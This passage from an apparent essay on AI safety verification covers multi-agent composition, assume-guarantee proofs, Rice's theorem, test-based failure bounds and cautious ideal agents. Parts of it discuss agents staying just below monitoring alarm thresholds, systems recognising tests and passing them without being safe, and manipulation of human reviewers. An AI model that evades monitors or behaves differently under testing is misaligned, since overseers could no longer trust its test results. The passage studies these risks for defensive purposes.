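McCullough suspected that feedback was essential to the problem. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) confirmed this by showing that noninterference still holds when systems are joined without feedback. Some stricter properties hold even with feedback. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, showed this for separability, which forbids any interaction between secret and public activity. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, recommended restrictiveness partly because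 it still holds when systems are joined.

Designers can therefore build systems that stay secure in combination if they choose the right property at the start, but they don't always do so. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld found in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that a condition enforced by several practical tools can fail when two programs run side by side. AI agents that negotiate and delegate reply to each other constantly, so feedback would be normal in a patchwork.

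### Promises between components

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method for proving a whole system safe from promises made by its parts. Păsăreanu (2012), in *Automated Compositional Verification*, writes ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ to mean that any system that contains component M and satisfies assumption A must also have property P. The simplest rule combines two such statements:

If ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩.

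Here "true" means no assumption, and ∥ means that the components run together. In the company's case, P is the property that no email contains confidential text. The sender, M₁, satisfies P if it never receives such text, which is assumption A. The reader, M₂, must therefore guarantee that it never passes on such text. M₂ doesn't guarantee this, so the proof fails, and the company learns which guarantee is missing before anyone connects the agents.

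Engineers have used the method on spacecraft software. One of Păsăreanu's examples is a Mars rover program that prevents incompatible activities, such as driving and taking a picture, from happening at the same time. Checking the whole system at once ran out of memory, while checking it component by component could handle more than five programs competing for the rover's equipment. Păsăreanu notes that the method isn't always better and can take much longer.

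Components often depend on each other, which makes the reasoning circular. The tutorial *Decomposing refinement proofs using assume-guarantee reasoning* explains that engineers may verify each of two components by assuming that the other behaves correctly. This can go wrong if, for example, the reader is guaranteed to pass on no secrets only as long as the sender sends none, and the sender is guaranteed to send none only as long as the reader passes none on. Both guarantees still hold if both components leak secrets from the start.

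Engineers can repair the argument by reasoning one time step at a time. They show that nothing leaks at the start, and that if both components have behaved properly up to any step k, both will also behave properly at step k + 1, so neither can be the first to fail. But Maier proved in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* that circular rules of this kind must miss some true conclusions if they never allow false ones.

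To use assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers need a precise property, a mathematical model of each component, and assumptions strong enough to prove the property but weak enough for the other components to satisfy. Păsăreanu says that finding these assumptions usually takes difficult manual work, although algorithms can learn them for components with a limited number of states. Nobody has a comparable model of a large language model's behaviour. Developers could test how often an agent violates an assumption about its behaviour, but small failure rates add up. If 20 agents each do so in at most one task in 1,000, the chance that at least one does is no more than 2 per cent. With 1,000 agents, this upper limit reaches 100 per cent and no longer provides any guarantee.

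McLean explains that the standard rules for combining components apply to properties that can be checked one run at a time, such as whether an email contains certain text. Confidentiality can't be checked this way, because whether outsiders can infer a secret depends on what else the system could have done. An update can therefore create a leak without adding any new behaviour. For example, a system that might produce any public output after any secret input reveals nothing, but it leaks if an update removes every possibility except repeating the previous secret input.

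Developers can avoid some of these problems by enforcing the promises with ordinary software around the agents. Tomašev and colleagues cite CaMeL, a system that controls where data may go even if an attacker manipulates the language model. The company could use similar software to stop confidential data from reaching the sender. Engineers could check the software's rules without understanding how either agent learned, although they would still have to decide which data to protect.

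### No obvious moment for the decisive test

A company that trains one large model can test it before release, but a patchwork of systems might never be released as a whole. Its parts could belong to many owners who replace them at different times, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not immediately recognise that the whole had reached human level. The last step to human level could also be sudden, because better coordinating software might let existing agents solve much harder problems even though none of them had changed since passing its tests.

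If the network changes gradually, each small update can pass a safety check that the combined change would fail. Suppose reviewers reject any update that raises the rate of unauthorised actions by more than 5 per cent. Fifty updates that each raise it by 4 per cent would all pass, and the rate would end up about seven times as high. Reviewers might not even notice the rise from a single update. If the rate started at one in 1,000 tasks, they would need about ten million runs of each version to detect a 4 per cent rise reliably, but only a few thousand to detect the sevenfold rise.

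The solution is to compare each version with a fixed starting point as well as with the previous version. The fixed margin in Buhl and colleagues' safety case serves a similar purpose, but there, one developer owns the system and keeps its records. In a network with hundreds of owners, it may be nobody's job to keep the original version or add up the changes.

Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring the network as a whole. Overseers would record the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how often new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether some agents are forming a stable, closely connected core. Because human-level ability might build up continuously, overseers would also track how fast collective ability grows. They could use these measurements to decide when to investigate, but would still need other evidence that the network was safe.

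### Harms that appear in no single system

Even a test of the whole network could miss harms that arise in the society around it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of their future even if AI ability never jumps suddenly and no AI system tries to seize power. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because those institutions need people to function.

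In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and labour's share has stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century. People earn money by working, and their spending steers production towards what they want. If AI could do nearly all the work more cheaply, companies would have strong reasons to use it, and most people would lose their main source of income. A government that relied on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make these changes harder to reverse.

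People could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. An agent that replaces an accountant and does the accounts correctly would pass any reasonable safety test. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning individual systems isn't enough, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. People might even become richer while they lost influence, so strong economic growth wouldn't rule out the problem.

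The argument is theoretical, and labour's stable share of income is some evidence that economies can adapt to automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to more complex work, whereas AI might do the complex work too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments would learn more from tracking labour's share of income and people's influence over decisions than from testing another model.

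### The case for many small systems

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) presents a world of many AI systems as safer than one built around a single, general-purpose agent. In Drexler's model, Comprehensive AI Services, AI could eventually perform almost any task, including developing new AI, but through separate services directed by people's goals. Sotala (2020) defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a very good translation system might need extensive knowledge of history and engineering, but its task ends when it delivers the translation.

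Developers can specify and test a bounded task more easily than good conduct in general. For a translation system, for example, they can collect realistic documents, ask experts to mark the translations, and deny the system any access or information it doesn't need. They can also use competing systems to check each other's work. Drexler argues that collusion between such systems is fragile and easy to disrupt.

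Developers can also learn from failures while the failures are still small. A poor translation usually does little harm, and reports from many users help developers improve the next version. If a service completes a million similar tasks with no serious failure, developers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about three in a million. That calculation works whatever learning method the service uses, as long as future tasks resemble past ones and the service doesn't behave differently when more is at stake. Nobody could build such a record for a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

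Drexler also disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about competition. He argues that competitive pressure gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose to rivals that don't. The disagreement depends largely on how much speed and quality a company would lose by keeping people in charge.

Drexler acknowledges that services bring "ample risks" and would reduce the problem of controlling general AI but not solve it. He also calls for more study of how to keep groups of services from behaving like a single agent. The reader and the sender were both bounded services, so we still need to check how services interact even when each has a narrow task.

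Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network could be "a more governable substrate" than a single human-level system, because overseers could regulate visible exchanges between agents instead of trying to understand a hidden reasoning process. They propose a controlled market for agents, with four layers of safeguards:

| Layer | Examples | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Controlled links to the outside world, verified owners, deposits that agents lose if they misbehave, automatic halts | Every useful link is also a possible leak |
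| Safety of each agent | Alignment training, resistance to manipulation, reliable shutdown | Safe agents can still combine unsafely |
| Monitoring | Tracking of the whole network, independent human overseers, attacks by testers | Agents may learn to stay just below fixed alarm levels |
| Regulation | Liability, insurance, common standards, limits on concentrated power | Responsibility is hard to assign when many agents contribute |

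Like Anthropic with its bumpers, they hope that the layers will tend to fail for different reasons. Some of the measures would help with the leaking agents. The market could separate agents that run code from agents that handle data, and send every request between them through a slow, monitored gateway. People would approve messages leaving the market. But agents could produce far more messages than people could read, and a very capable system might manipulate the reviewers.

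The safeguards would also add checks that make an agent slower and more expensive, so it could lose customers to careless competitors. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, though they admit that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

Such a market also might not exist unless someone deliberately builds it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) observes that an unplanned market with open boundaries would in practice just be AI agents taking part in the existing human economy. Overseers would have to add gateways and identity checks after businesses already depended on agents that worked without them.

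## Is there a limit in principle to verifying an unfamiliar system?

A safety checker that worked on any program would make the route to human-level AI much less important, because developers could apply it to a brain-like system, a patchwork of agents or a newly discovered design. The fifth step of the argument is that no such checker can exist. This is a theorem, but it rules out less than some writers claim.

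### Rice's theorem

The mathematician H. G. Rice published the theorem in 1953. It concerns what a program does, such as whether it ever deletes a file without permission, and not how its text looks, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that behaviour.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt or run forever. Suppose a perfect halting checker existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will halt and halting otherwise. The checker is wrong about this program, so no perfect checker can exist.

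The same reasoning applies to safety. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses opening a safe as his example of a forbidden action. Take any program P and build a new program, Q, with two instructions:

1. Run P inside a sealed simulation, where it can't affect anything outside.
2. When P finishes, open the safe.

Q opens the safe if P halts, but never reaches the second instruction if P runs forever. Q is therefore safe only if P never halts, so a perfect safety checker could tell us whether P halts by checking Q. Since P could be any program, the checker would solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible. This is true even if the checker can read all of Q's code and has no limit on its running time.

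A program can be short and easy to read and still defeat a checker. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks the even numbers in turn and opens the safe if it finds an exception. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so the program passes any realistic test, but certifying that it will never open the safe would mean proving the conjecture. He ran a version for a million steps, and the safe stayed closed. A similar program, based on the false claim that every square is below one million, opened the safe at step 1,001.

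Danger is easier to confirm than safety in these examples. An inspector who sees a program open the safe knows that it is dangerous, but a year of watching without incident doesn't prove that it never will be. For some other requirements, the inspector can't always confirm either one. If a program must eventually answer every request and one request has waited an hour, the program may be stuck or just slow.

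### Proving one program safe

Rice's theorem means that no safety checker can handle every program, always finish and always be right. A checker can still be right every time it approves a program if it is allowed to reject or give up on programs it can't settle, but it will then turn away some safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows how to build a safe program that gets turned away for any checker of this kind. The program searches for evidence that the checker would accept as proof of its safety. If it finds any, it opens a safe that it is supposed to leave shut. A reliable checker can never approve this program, so the program never opens the safe and is harmless.

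The theorem still allows proofs that particular programs are safe. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) gives the simple example of an agent that never acts. The seL4 operating system core is a much more useful example. Engineers can also limit themselves to kinds of programs they can check. For example, eBPF lets people add small programs to the core of an operating system, and its verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe. It also rejects some programs that are safe, but programmers can often rewrite these so that they pass.

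*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to AI. It proposes that developers start with a limited set of components proven safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. Developers could build infinitely many different systems this way, all provably safe.

Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million short, randomly generated programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among programs with 24 instructions, the longest tested, watching for eight steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones, and watching for 32 steps missed 0.2 per cent. Watching for 128 steps caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. He concludes that the programs the theorem relies on are rare unless someone designs them to defeat a checker.

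This is only partly reassuring about AI, because AI systems aren't random programs. Anthropic warned that retraining a system until it passes its tests can select for systems that pass without being safe. Programs that misbehave only after the test might therefore be much more common among AI systems than in Pérez-Acle's sample.

### Designed systems and discovered systems

The route matters here because some routes give developers much more to base a proof on. Suppose a lift must never move with its doors open. A designer can build the controller together with the proof that it meets this requirement, by including a rule that cuts power to the motor whenever a door is open. She then needs to check only that the rule works and that nothing can bypass it.

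A neural network trained to run the same lift might also never move it with the doors open. But that could depend on thousands of the network's numerical values acting together, and training set them to whatever worked, whether or not anyone could explain them. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof that the network is safe, but nothing about the training makes such a proof short or easy to find. The same is true of a powerful learning method discovered by accident, whose inventor may know that it works without knowing why.

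Jilk adds that developers have to redo a proof whenever they change the code. If the system learns, the proof also has to cover every sequence of experiences the system might have. Microprocessor designers can work to a stable specification because people have built microprocessors before. Jilk expects both the design and the specification of a general AI to change often, because nobody has built one. On an unexpected route, developers would have even less previous work to rely on.

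Jilk considers avoiding some of this work with a "deontological governor", a separate program that would check each action the AI proposes and block any that breaks the rules. Developers would have to verify the governor only once, no matter how the AI learned. The designer of the lift could do the same by adding a program that checks the trained network's commands against her door rule before they reach the motor.

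A rule may be harder to write for a general agent than for a lift. If the agent can write and start other programs, the governor has to judge whether those programs are safe, so Rice's theorem applies again. Jilk suggests that every successor could be required to use the same governor. That would limit the agent to successors with the same kinds of inputs and outputs, and developers would still need to stop it from tampering with the governor.

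Another possibility is a system that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility, the score it is built to maximise. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites a 2003 proposal for such a system, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The system could keep changing without losing its guarantee. But the guarantee would be about the score, so a badly chosen score could still lead it to behave like Russell and colleagues' robot vacuum cleaner.

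### Finite systems that are too large to check

Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. A machine with m bits of memory has 2<sup>m</sup> possible states. If it runs for that many steps without outside input, it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. A checker could therefore run the machine for 2<sup>m</sup> steps and know for certain whether it would ever open the safe.

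This is rarely practical. A machine with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> states, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. An ordinary laptop has over a hundred billion bits of memory.

A checker that always predicts correctly what a program will do must sometimes take about as long as running the program to the end. Suppose a program has to finish within T steps. It can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any checker that answers well before the deadline will be wrong about this program. Pérez-Acle wrote a program of this kind against each of eight checkers, and only the checker that ran its program for the full time got it right.

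These are worst cases, and a proof can often cover a huge number of cases at once. For example, we can prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even without trying every pair. But to find such a proof for an AI system, developers need to know something about its structure. They may know enough if they designed that structure, but not if they found it by training.

### Machines that always halt

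The proof of Rice's theorem uses programs that might run forever, so one reply is to build AI that always halts. Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations and then stops. If its input is always L bits long, a computer could in principle answer the question by trying all 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs and judging every output.

The number of inputs is again the difficulty. There are about 10<sup>2,408</sup> possible 1,000-character prompts, at eight bits per character, and Melo and colleagues accept that checking them all is impractical. They also stress that making a system halt only makes its alignment possible to check in principle, and does not make the system aligned.

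Melo and colleagues find it more practical to filter what the network produces. A judge program examines each output and replaces any that it rejects with a default that it is sure to accept. As long as the network and the judge both halt, every final output meets the judge's standard, even if the network's design is completely unfamiliar and nobody understands it. However, someone has to write a judge that recognises harmful outputs, which they call the main difficulty in practice. There also has to be a safe default. A chatbot can refuse to answer, but software flying an aircraft can't just stop giving commands.

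Even among systems that always halt, no checker can correctly identify every safe one if requests can be of any length. Imagine an assistant that receives a request of n characters and simulates some program P for n steps. If P has finished by then, the assistant opens the safe. Otherwise, it gives a polite reply. This assistant always halts, but it is safe for every request only if P runs forever. A perfect checker for such assistants would again solve the halting problem.

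Agents raise a similar difficulty because they run a language model repeatedly, and the series of runs may never halt even though each run does. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps, and they would limit a check to something like 2<sup>80</sup> cases. A million computers, each checking a billion cases a second, would still need about 38 years to check that many. A limit that made checking easy might also make the agent too restricted to do a person's job.

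### Claims that advanced AI cannot be verified

Some writers conclude that people can never verify advanced AI, or never make it fully safe. Their arguments differ, but none shows that every unfamiliar system is impossible to verify.

Jilk argues that people "cannot achieve certainty or proof" that a general AI will have good outcomes. His theorem, a version of Rice's theorem for agents, shows that no automated procedure can check every agent against a set of rules. He accepts that someone might still prove a particular agent obeys the rules, so his wider conclusion depends on a separate argument about the physical world. Even if an agent always followed its rules, nobody could predict all the consequences, because some physical systems are chaotic and models of human behaviour are much less reliable than physics. This is a good reason not to promise certain outcomes, but it also applies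 to bridges and medicines.

Yampolskiy (2016) argues in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* that AI is unverifiable because whoever checks a proof might make a mistake, so someone else has to check the checker, and so on without end. This infinite regress applies equally to school arithmetic, so it can't show that AI is harder to verify than a calculator. It rules out complete certainty, but practical safety needs only a low enough chance of error, which several independent checks can provide. Yampolskiy himself says that probabilistic checking should give "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for".

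Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, makes the stronger claim that the problem of controlling AI has no solution. He focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that a simple program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable. He reasons correctly that a solution for the hardest case would also cover easier ones, but the easier ones might have solutions even if the hardest does not. He also quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objects that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible mind, which a single counterexample would disprove.

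Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that full alignment is impossible even in principle, because the creativity and independence an agent needs to be useful also allow it to deceive and disobey. This is a reason to expect trouble, but an agent that can deceive and disobey won't necessarily do so. Minai instead aims for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone, which is closer to what a safety case tries to show.

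### Does safety conflict with generality?

The most ambitious claim comes from Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He accepts that a checker could in principle settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe. His main argument is that no procedure can certify that a system that rewrites itself will stay safe unless the system stops changing what it does, and that it would then no longer be general.

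He considers a rule that turns each version of a program into the next. He proves that, under certain conditions, no procedure can determine for every program whether the next rewrite will change its safety status. From this he concludes that even when people know the current version is safe, no procedure can determine whether the next one will be.

His own example shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. Here, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rewriting rule removes all the program's answers except the one for input 0. No program is safe after that, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe also knows that the next one won't be. The theorem still holds for this example, but only because a program's status stays the same exactly when it was already unsafe, and no procedure can identify every unsafe program. The difficulty is therefore in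 checking the current version rather than in predicting the next one.

A filter like the one Melo and colleagues propose is also a counterexample to the general claim. The network inside the filter could keep changing indefinitely while every version met the judge's standard, as long as the system couldn't alter the filter. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that his theorem may not apply if developers allow only certain rewrites, though he thinks developers would then lose some of the benefits of self-improvement.

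A system can also learn new kinds of work without rewriting its code, by storing what it learns in memory. Because its program stays the same, one proof could in principle cover everything it would ever learn. The proof would be very hard to write because it would have to allow for every possible experience, as Jilk warned, but the theorem doesn't make it impossible.

Gumbau Mezquita also rejects using one AI to supervise another, because each supervisor would need its own supervisor. His proof assumes that the supervisors keep rewriting themselves, but developers could freeze a supervisor's code. He objects, against Melo and colleagues, that no procedure can certify a property across all possible finite machines. Developers rarely need that, since they need to check only the machines they plan to run and those that the system could turn into.

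### What a clean test record shows

Without a proof, developers can test a system and work out how confident the results should make them. Suppose it passes 10,000 independent tests, drawn at random from the situations it will meet in use. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − p)<sup>10,000</sup>. That chance falls to 5 per cent when:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10,000</sup> ≈ 0.0003

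The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.03 per cent, or 300 failures in a million uses. If the true rate were any higher, the system would pass every test less than one time in twenty. The true rate could be far lower, but these tests can't show that. To lower the bound to one failure in ten million uses, the developers would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

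The calculation works for a completely new design too, but only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. The bound gets much worse when they don't:

| What happened in the 10,000 tests | Upper bound | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| All were independent and resembled real use | 0.03% | 300 |
| Testers repeated 100 situations 100 times each, in different words | 3% | 29,500 |
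| They left out situations that make up 1% of real use | 1.03% | 10,300 |
| The system recognised half of them as tests | 0.06% | 600 |
| It recognised 99% of them | 3% | 30,000 |
| It recognised all of them | None | Unknown |

The row on repeated situations assumes that wording makes no difference, so the developers have effectively run only 100 tests. For the omitted situations, the bound has to allow for the system failing every time.

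The last three rows assume that the system behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and never mistakes real use for a test. If it recognises a fraction *a* of the tests, only the remaining tests provide evidence, and the bound becomes roughly 0.03 per cent divided by 1 − *a*. Developers need to know *a* to use this correction, but they may be unable to measure it in a system that reasons silently.

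Changing the design also weakens the bound, because developers tested the old version. They can keep some of the evidence if they can show that the change affects few uses. If it affects at most one use in 1,000, the bound rises from 0.03 to 0.13 per cent. Developers of a familiar model may be able to justify such a limit from experience with earlier updates. Developers who switch to a new learning method have no such experience, so their count of successful tests starts again from zero.

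Gumbau Mezquita describes an extreme case in which a system changes along with its tests. Each version passes every test so far but would fail the next one. Developers who added one test per version would see a perfect record forever, even though every version was unsafe. He doesn't suggest that this would happen by accident. The case also depends on the tests following a known order, and developers could prevent it by drawing new tests at random from real use.

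Even with random tests, errors add up over many versions. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies a gate that accepts or rejects each change a system proposes to itself. If the gate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting each harmful change, and the system proposes 1,000 of them, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one gets through. To limit the total risk, the gate has to become stricter over time while still accepting useful changes. The paper proves that this is possible in some settings and impossible in others.

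The same calculation shows why it is hard to achieve both by testing. Suppose a version counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 0.03 per cent of uses. An unsafe version has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing 10,000 tests, and every extra 2,310 tests halve that chance. If developers run 2,310 more tests on each new version than on the last, the total chance of ever accepting an unsafe one stays below 10 per cent. But as the number of tests grows, even a version that fails once in ten million uses will eventually fail a test, so developers will reject good versions too. If the system can recognise every test, adding more does nothing to stop an unsafe version.

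## Can a theory of ideal agents say anything before the design is known?

Before a system's code exists to analyze, researchers can prove things about an ideal agent, which they define by how well it learns and plans, whatever it is made of. If capable systems of every design come to resemble that agent as they improve, results about it would apply to a brain-like system or an undiscovered method as well as to a language model. This approach needs both the proofs and good evidence of the resemblance, and so far researchers have made much more progress on the proofs.

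The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It tries to earn as much reward as possible in an unknown environment by considering every environment that a computer program could produce. This requires unlimited time to calculate, so no real computer could run it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a measure of machine intelligence that averages an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. AIXI has the highest possible score, so researchers treat it as an upper limit for agents of any design.

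### How AIXI learns and chooses

Any learner needs some preference among explanations before it sees data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with a rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. Suppose the rule leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. Most people would guess that it leaves 0 unchanged too. But about 288 quintillion rules fit the three observations, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible answers for 0. Experience with earlier rules doesn't solve the problem, because nothing in the data shows that the next rule will resemble them.

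AIXI prefers short programs. If ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, AIXI gives it a starting weight of 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. It drops any program whose predictions turn out wrong. The weight of a possible history is:

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup>

Here a₁ is the agent's first action and e₁ is what it receives in return, which consists of an observation and a reward, r₁. The sum covers every program that would produce e₁…eₘ in response to the actions a₁…aₘ. At step t, AIXI takes the action:

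aₜ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

Each "max" runs over the actions available at one step, and each Σ runs over what the agent might receive next. AIXI finds the best final action for every possible history, then works backwards from the last step, m, to the present.

Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen so far. It has ten turns on a machine with an old lever, which pays 0.6 per pull, and a new lever that nobody has tried. In environment A, whose program is 10 bits long, the new lever always pays 1. In environment B, whose program is 12 bits long, the new lever pays nothing and breaks the machine, so neither lever pays again. The programs' weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, which gives A an 80 per cent chance and B a 20 per cent chance. Ten pulls of the old lever earn 6. The new lever earns 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8 on average, so AIXI pulls it on the first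 turn, and if B is true it earns nothing in all ten turns.

If B had the 10-bit program and A had the 12-bit one, the new lever's average reward would be only 2, and AIXI would pull the old lever every time. The old lever gives the same reward in both environments, so AIXI would never find out whether the new one was safe.

Program lengths depend on the programming language, so a different language could reverse this decision. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg is sceptical of the whole approach partly for this reason. In *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a chapter on the prediction method that AIXI uses, he points out that the probability of a given sequence can differ by any ratio between two equally legitimate choices of machine.

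Ebtekar and colleagues reply that researchers should measure length on a machine that already has access to everything the learner knows, including other programming languages. They prove that another predictor can do much better than this ideal one only if its code contains additional information about the data. The result holds for every program, including kinds nobody has invented, so the theory is attractive for unexpected routes. But the result concerns accurate prediction, and an agent that will eventually predict well can still break the machine on its first turn.

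### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The broken machine is a trap, a situation from which no later action can recover what was lost. Guarantees for reinforcement learning usually limit an agent's regret, which is the reward it misses compared with the best strategy. If the new lever gave no reward but left the machine working, an agent could try it once, lose 0.6, and go back to the old one. Over 1,000 turns, that loss averages 0.0006 per turn, and the average keeps shrinking with more turns. If the lever breaks the machine, the agent loses 0.6 on every turn from then on.

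A better learning rule can't fix this. Suppose an agent has to open one of two identical doors. Behind one it will earn full reward for ever, and behind the other it will earn nothing. If it simply picks a door, it fails completely when the trap is behind that door. If it tosses a coin, it has a 50 per cent chance of failure wherever the trap is. No agent can therefore guarantee low regret in both cases.

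Most textbook results assume that an agent can always get back to where it was. This is reasonable for a program learning a board game, which can start again after losing, but not for an agent that could copy itself onto the internet or cause a fatal accident. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a 2021 proof that an agent certain to end up acting optimally in any environment must eventually try every possible sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

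### The pessimistic agent

An agent that can't safely explore by itself could let someone else do the exploring. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an ideal agent that assumes the worst and sometimes hands control to a mentor, who may be a person or a program that people already trust. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates the weights of its world models, which describe how the environment might work, and its mentor models, which describe how the mentor might act.
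2. It takes the world models with the highest weights until their total weight exceeds a fraction β, such as 95 per cent.
3. It judges each plan by the reward it would expect in the worst of those models, and picks the plan with the best result.
4. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random, according to their weights, and estimates how much the mentor would earn. If that is higher than its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor act. It also does so if its own worst-case estimate is zero.

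In the lever example, A has 80 per cent of the weight. If β is 95 per cent, the agent must also consider B. The new lever earns nothing in B, so the agent pulls the old one. If β were 75 per cent, it would consider only A and pull the new lever. The cautious version can still learn, because it sometimes lets the mentor act. A mentor who knows that the new lever is safe will pull it, and the agent will then see that B is false.

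The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. With at least the following probability, the agent never causes E for the first time:

1 − (1 − β)/(c<sub>E</sub>w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the starting weight of the true environment, μ, and c<sub>E</sub> is a positive constant that depends on E. As β approaches 1, so does the probability that either the mentor causes E first or E never happens.

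The proof uses a false world model that matches the true environment exactly until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, the agent's observations fit both models equally well. If β is close enough to 1, the false model probably stays in the set the agent considers. If it does, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers to the mentor, even if the designers never described E or thought of it.

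The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The true environment is one of the agent's world models, and the mentor's way of acting is one of its mentor models.
- Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some positive minimum.
- The world models include every environment that a program can compute within chosen limits on time and memory, and a program can check whether E has happened within somewhat tighter limits.

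The theorem also allows the mentor to cause E, so it prevents a catastrophe only if the mentor would never cause one.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position, and that the probability of the agent deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

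These results hold only in the limit, and Cohen and Hutter do not say how long the agent will take to match the mentor. They say the safety guarantee requires accepting "intractability", because nobody could do the necessary calculations with such a broad set of models. Pessimism also discourages the agent from exploring by itself, so it depends on the mentor to discover strategies that the agent considers too risky to try.

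The agent can need to be extremely pessimistic. The quantity c<sub>E</sub>w(μ) is the starting weight of the false model. Suppose the agent has watched its mentor long enough to give the true environment half of the total weight, and the false model's program is 20 bits longer than the true environment's. For a 99 per cent guarantee, the models the agent ignores can have no more than about five billionths of the total weight. If the false model's program were 100 bits longer, the limit would be about 4 in 10<sup>33</sup>.

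### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 agent is simpler. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall as low as −L, where L is a large number. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and a lot to lose. If the best value it expects falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. A mentor also takes over at random, less often over time but for longer stretches. The chance that such a stretch begins at a given step falls from 10 per cent at step 1,000 to 1 per cent at step 1 million.

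The agent never causes an event E before a mentor does if:

L ≥ 2<sup>K(E)+C</sup>

K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. This guarantee is certain, whereas the 2020 result was only probable. But each extra bit needed to recognise E doubles the L designers must choose.

The new agent also falls noticeably short of its best mentor on at most about T<sup>2/3</sup> of the first T steps, which bounds how long it takes to learn. This bound can hold even when there are traps, because Ebtekar and Cohen compare the agent with what a mentor could achieve from the agent's present position, not with the best the agent could have achieved from the start.

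In practice the bound is very weak. It limits the sum of the squared shortfalls, and one of its terms is 6(L + 1)<sup>2</sup>T<sup>2/3</sup>. No shortfall can be larger than 1, so the bound rules nothing out until T is larger than this term. If L is 1,000, enough for an event with K(E) + C just under 10 bits, T must exceed about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> steps, which is nearly seven million years at a million steps a second. The agent might learn much faster than the bound requires, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

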